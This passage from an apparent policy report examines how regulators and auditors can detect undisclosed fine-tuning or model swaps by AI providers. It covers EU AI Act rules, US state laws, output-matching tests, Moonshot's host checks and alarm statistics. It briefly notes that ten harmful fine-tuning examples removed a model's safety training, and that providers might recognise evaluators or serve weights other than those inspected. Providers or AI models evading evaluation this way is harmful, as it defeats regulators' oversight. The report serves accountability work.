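where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training run. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Another company would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A billion tokens of court judgments would use one five-thousandth of that.

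An auditor who sees only replies can't measure $D$, however many tests they run, because training runs of very different lengths can produce the same weights. In the extreme case, a company could train for months at a learning rate of zero and finish with the weights it started with. A large change in behaviour doesn't imply a long run either, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

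The threshold probably matters for Cursor's Composer 2. A Cursor employee's statement implies that the company's own training used about three times as much compute as training the Kimi base did. If the employee counted compute as the guidelines do, that is about nine times the threshold. No test of Composer's replies could have supplied that estimate.

Even the company doing the fine-tuning may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't estimate the figure, Freshfields explains, it should compare the compute it used for fine-tuning with a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones), and with a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

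The threshold doesn't apply to developers that fine-tune their own models. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the fine-tuned version always counts as the same model.

### Updating the Model Report

A different EU rule covers developers that retrain their own models. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. One example in the Code is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies.

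A model's replies are fairly good evidence that its tendencies have changed. If it refused 95% of harmful requests in February and 60% in March, its tendencies have changed, whatever the cause. It is harder to tell whether the change undermines the developer's explanation. The AI Office can read the full report, while the public gets at most a summary.

Outside tests could help most with timing. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change, then give the AI Office access within five business days unless the Office allows a delay. Each update includes a dated changelog, so an auditor who finds a large change on March 10 could give the AI Office that date to check against the changelog. A missing entry wouldn't prove a breach, because the developer may reasonably have judged the change immaterial.

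### What the Commission can demand to see

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it requested from the provider isn't enough to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, providers face fines if they give incomplete or misleading information or refuse access.

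*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, allows that access to include the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's employees have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This removes one way for the provider to study what the evaluators test, though the provider may still be able to recognise them.

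Access to the servers matters as much as access to the weights, because a provider could hand over a genuine copy of the promised weights while serving different ones. With both kinds of access, an investigator can check which file the servers load.

### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act now has a similar rule and the same definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

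A model's replies can show that it changed on a certain date, and anyone can look for a transparency report published around then. The replies can't show that the model took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, though the developers of well-known models may have disclosed this. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so a small undisclosed fine-tune may be legal even if a test reliably detects it. This is a particular problem for the most sensitive tests, which can detect a single training step.

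New York's law also leaves out many of the companies that auditors have tested. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier developers, so most of the resellers and hosts that failed the tests described in earlier sections would probably fall outside the law. It is less clear how the law would treat a host that secretly fine-tuned a frontier model.

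Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo on a related difficulty. The memo allows a developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated company to describe the limits of its own knowledge.

Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. An earlier version of the California bill would have required them annually from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), and New York dropped its audit provision (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. In New York, enforcement starts in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

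Outside auditors are coming through the White House accord instead. President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

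An auditor with access to a company's systems doesn't need to infer fine-tuning from replies. Output tests would still be useful for checking that the public service matches what the company showed the auditor.

The auditors' independence is a separate concern. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. The EU at least partly addresses the question for experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, by requiring the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

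### The model evaluated and the model served

An audit or benchmark score applies to the version tested, which may not be the version people use. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The score, which ranked second, came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

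Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the difference was partly disclosed. Both versions existed at once, so monitoring the released model from its first day would have detected no change. An equality test could have revealed the difference, since anyone could download the released model and compare its replies with those on LMArena.

A regulator that certifies a model could prepare for this problem by recording the model's outputs during the evaluation. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) presents a method of this kind for image generators. A contract specifies the certified generator's exact weights and settings. During enrolment, the auditor collects images from that generator and trains a detector on them. Later, the auditor checks whether an image from the public service could plausibly have come from the certified generator.

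The detector divides each image into patches and looks at fine noise patterns instead of the subject of the picture. It gives every patch a suspicion score and averages the highest ones to get a score $s(x)$ for the whole image. The auditor accepts the image if

$$s(x) \le \tau_\alpha$$

where the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ is set so that a share $\alpha$ of genuine images would fail. With 10,000 genuine images kept aside for this purpose and $\alpha = 1\%$, about 100 of them score above the threshold.

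The hardest replacements to detect were close relatives of the certified generator. The table shows the share of replacements that the detector caught.

| Replacement | One image, 1% false alarms | One image, 0.1% false alarms | Five images, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same StyleGAN family, different training setup | 96.4% | 71.5% | 99.0% |
| Another version of Stable Diffusion | 92.6% | 62.4% | 98.3% |

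The detector did worst when Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaced 1.4. Testing one image at a time, it caught 85.9% of the 1.5 images with a 1% false alarm rate. Stability AI's partners had fine-tuned both versions from the same earlier one, so this pair is the closest in the study to undisclosed fine-tuning. The same approach would probably do worse on text, because a short reply contains far less information than an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

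Changes to how the provider ran the same weights could be even harder to detect. When the provider halved the number of steps Stable Diffusion 2.1 used to generate each image, the detector caught the change 80.9% of the time. Yao and Juarez left out 8-bit quantization because it is a common default.

The five-image results assume that all five images come from the replacement. A provider that mixed in genuine images would weaken the signal, which is partly why the researchers focused on single images.

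Enrolment also depends on honesty at the start, because if the generator had already been altered, later outputs would be compared with the altered version. The method can't determine whether a later change is harmless or malicious. The contract in these experiments allows no changes at all, so even unannounced image compression counts as a violation. Honest variation can still occur, but the contract settles in advance who has to announce it.

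### Moonshot's checks on hosts of its models

Developers can check their business partners without any new law. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, tests companies that host them. It began after users complained about tool calls, the structured messages a model writes to make other software run a search or edit a file. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. The main score measures how often the two call a tool on the same requests:

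$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of requests on which the official API calls a tool, $b$ the number on which the host does, and $m$ the number on which both do. A second score is the share of the host's tool calls that are correctly formatted.

Moonshot set the pass mark by measuring how much its own service's results varied between runs. When it reran the official API for its K2-0905 model, the average $F_1$ was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%, so it accepted hosts that scored above 80%. For its K2 Thinking model, the average was 76% and the pass mark was 73%.

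In November 2025, 12 of 14 outside deployments of K2-0905 passed on this score, as did 11 of 13 for K2 Thinking. Some deployments did well on one score and poorly on the other. Groq's 1,042 tool calls for K2-0905 all had the correct format, but its $F_1$ was only 69.52%. Since the official API made 1,274 calls, that $F_1$ means only about 805 of Groq's calls were on requests where the official API also made one. Together passed on $F_1$, but 28% of its calls had the wrong format.

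Failing a test doesn't show that a host altered the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer running Moonshot's published weights, unaltered, on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The first results were so bad that the engineer called the performance "broken".

Moonshot AI has since replaced the original checker with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released alongside Kimi K2.6 and describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot traced a significant share of complaints about poor benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, so the new checker first tests whether the host enforces the right ones. Five other tests cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, hard mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems require long answers, which can reveal damage from quantization that short tests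 miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

These tests measure whether a host provides good service, not whether it serves the original weights. A host that fine-tuned Kimi on court judgments might pass all six. It would also know some of the questions, since Moonshot published half of the original tool-call set so that others could run the check.

Moonshot's enforcement is mild. It plans a public leaderboard, gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and helps repair the open-source software many of them use. The risk of losing customers after a poor result is probably the strongest incentive for most hosts.

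A customer with a contract can also write the test into it. The contract could name the model version, sampling settings, test, pass mark and number of repeats. A host that fell below the pass mark would then be in breach, and the customer wouldn't have to prove whether the cause was fine-tuning, quantization or a bug. If the customer cares about the weights themselves, the contract also needs to require the host to announce changes and let the customer see the records.

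### Checking a thousand endpoints every day

Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 endpoints every day with a test that has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and that on a given day 1% of the endpoints, or 10, differ from their references. The test flags 8 of those 10. It also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50, so only about one alarm in seven is true.

The ratio of true to false alarms depends on how common changes are as well as on the test. If $\pi$ is the share of endpoints that have changed, then

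$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

After one alarm, the odds that an endpoint has changed are $\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05}$, or about 0.16. The alarm is substantial evidence because it multiplies the odds by the second fraction, 16, but the odds started at 1 to 99.

One percent may be too high an estimate of the share of endpoints that have changed if a regulator is looking only for changes since the previous day. The log probability study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about 2.4 a day among 1,000 endpoints. The test would then give about two true alarms a day and still give 50 false ones.

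Repeating the test helps a great deal if the errors are independent and the changes last. It matters how the regulator combines the results.

| Rule for flagging an endpoint | Changed endpoints flagged, out of 10 | Unchanged endpoints flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm in one test | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Two alarms in two tests | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Three alarms in three tests | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |
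| At least one alarm in seven tests | 10.0 | 299 | 3% |
| At least four alarms in seven tests | 9.7 | 0.2 | 98% |

Requiring three alarms in a row removes nearly all false alarms but misses half of the real changes. Waiting a week and requiring four alarms out of seven catches nearly all the real changes, with hardly any more false alarms. The worst approach is to test daily and treat any single alarm as a finding, because that would flag about 30% of unchanged endpoints every week.

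The errors often won't be independent. Suppose ten of the unchanged endpoints have moved to new chips, and the test is sensitive enough to flag them every time. The four-out-of-seven rule would flag all ten, so about half of its flags would be wrong, and repeating the test would never clear them. Similarly, a fine-tune that the test can't detect today will probably go undetected tomorrow.

### What an alarm can justify

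A single alarm can justify asking the provider, for example, whether it changed the weights, system prompt, numerical precision or hardware on a certain date. The question does little harm to an honest company. At 57 alarms a day, however, the regulator would do better to repeat each test before asking, which would leave about nine alarms a day.

Providers may not answer questions that they have no legal duty to answer. In the log probability study, none of the providers the researchers asked confirmed or denied a change. A formal request under the EU's AI Act is stronger because a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a complaint with the European Commission.

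Before demanding records, a regulator should have repeated alarms and have checked the obvious innocent explanations. The useful records are deployment logs, fingerprints of the weight files, training logs and past system prompts. The regulator should request them quickly. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documentation of a model's design, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years, but it doesn't specifically include server logs in that requirement. In the Reflection 70B dispute, weights released a month later couldn't establish what the API had served at the time.

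When a rule is about weights, training compute or disclosure, a regulator can't impose a penalty based on an alarm alone. It has to show the fact that triggers the duty, which a p-value doesn't do. In the EU, for example, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. In urgent cases it can take a model off the market sooner, but it still needs an initial finding that the provider broke the law.

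When a duty concerns the replies themselves, the parties don't need to infer anything about hidden weights. If a contract requires a service to refuse certain requests, saved replies in which it complied with those requests are direct evidence of a breach. A host's failure on an agreed test is also direct evidence. The parties may still argue about sampling error or whether the replies are authentic.

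### Why test from outside if the law allows inspection?

Inspecting a company's records and model weights can reveal things that output tests can't. Training logs can show how much compute the company used. A fingerprint of the weights can show whether they changed, even if the fine-tuning barely affected ordinary replies. System records can show whether the company changed the prompt or the weights, which may be impossible to tell from the replies. A regulator that can inspect all this but relies on replies alone will make avoidable mistakes, both missing fine-tuning that happened and finding it where there was none.

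A regulator that relies only on output tests could also give a provider an undeserved defense. The provider could cite a year of passed tests, even if those tests had little power to detect the change that mattered or covered only replies sent to accounts the provider knew were used for testing.

But inspection is slow and intermittent. The AI Office has to request information and then justify an evaluation, which it can't do every day for every service. Output tests are cheap enough to run continuously and don't require the provider's permission. They also work on hosts and resellers that frontier laws don't cover. Because they test what the customer receives, they can catch mistakes the provider doesn't know about. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of its serving bugs in 2025, despite having full access to its own systems.

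The two methods work best together, especially for closed models. A regulator with access to the weights has a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders lack. During an inspection, it could check that the servers load those weights, use the weights to find prompts whose replies are most sensitive to changes in the model, and record the replies. Afterwards, it could send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with normal traffic. If the replies stopped matching, the regulator would know which inspected version to compare with the current one and could ask to inspect the servers again.
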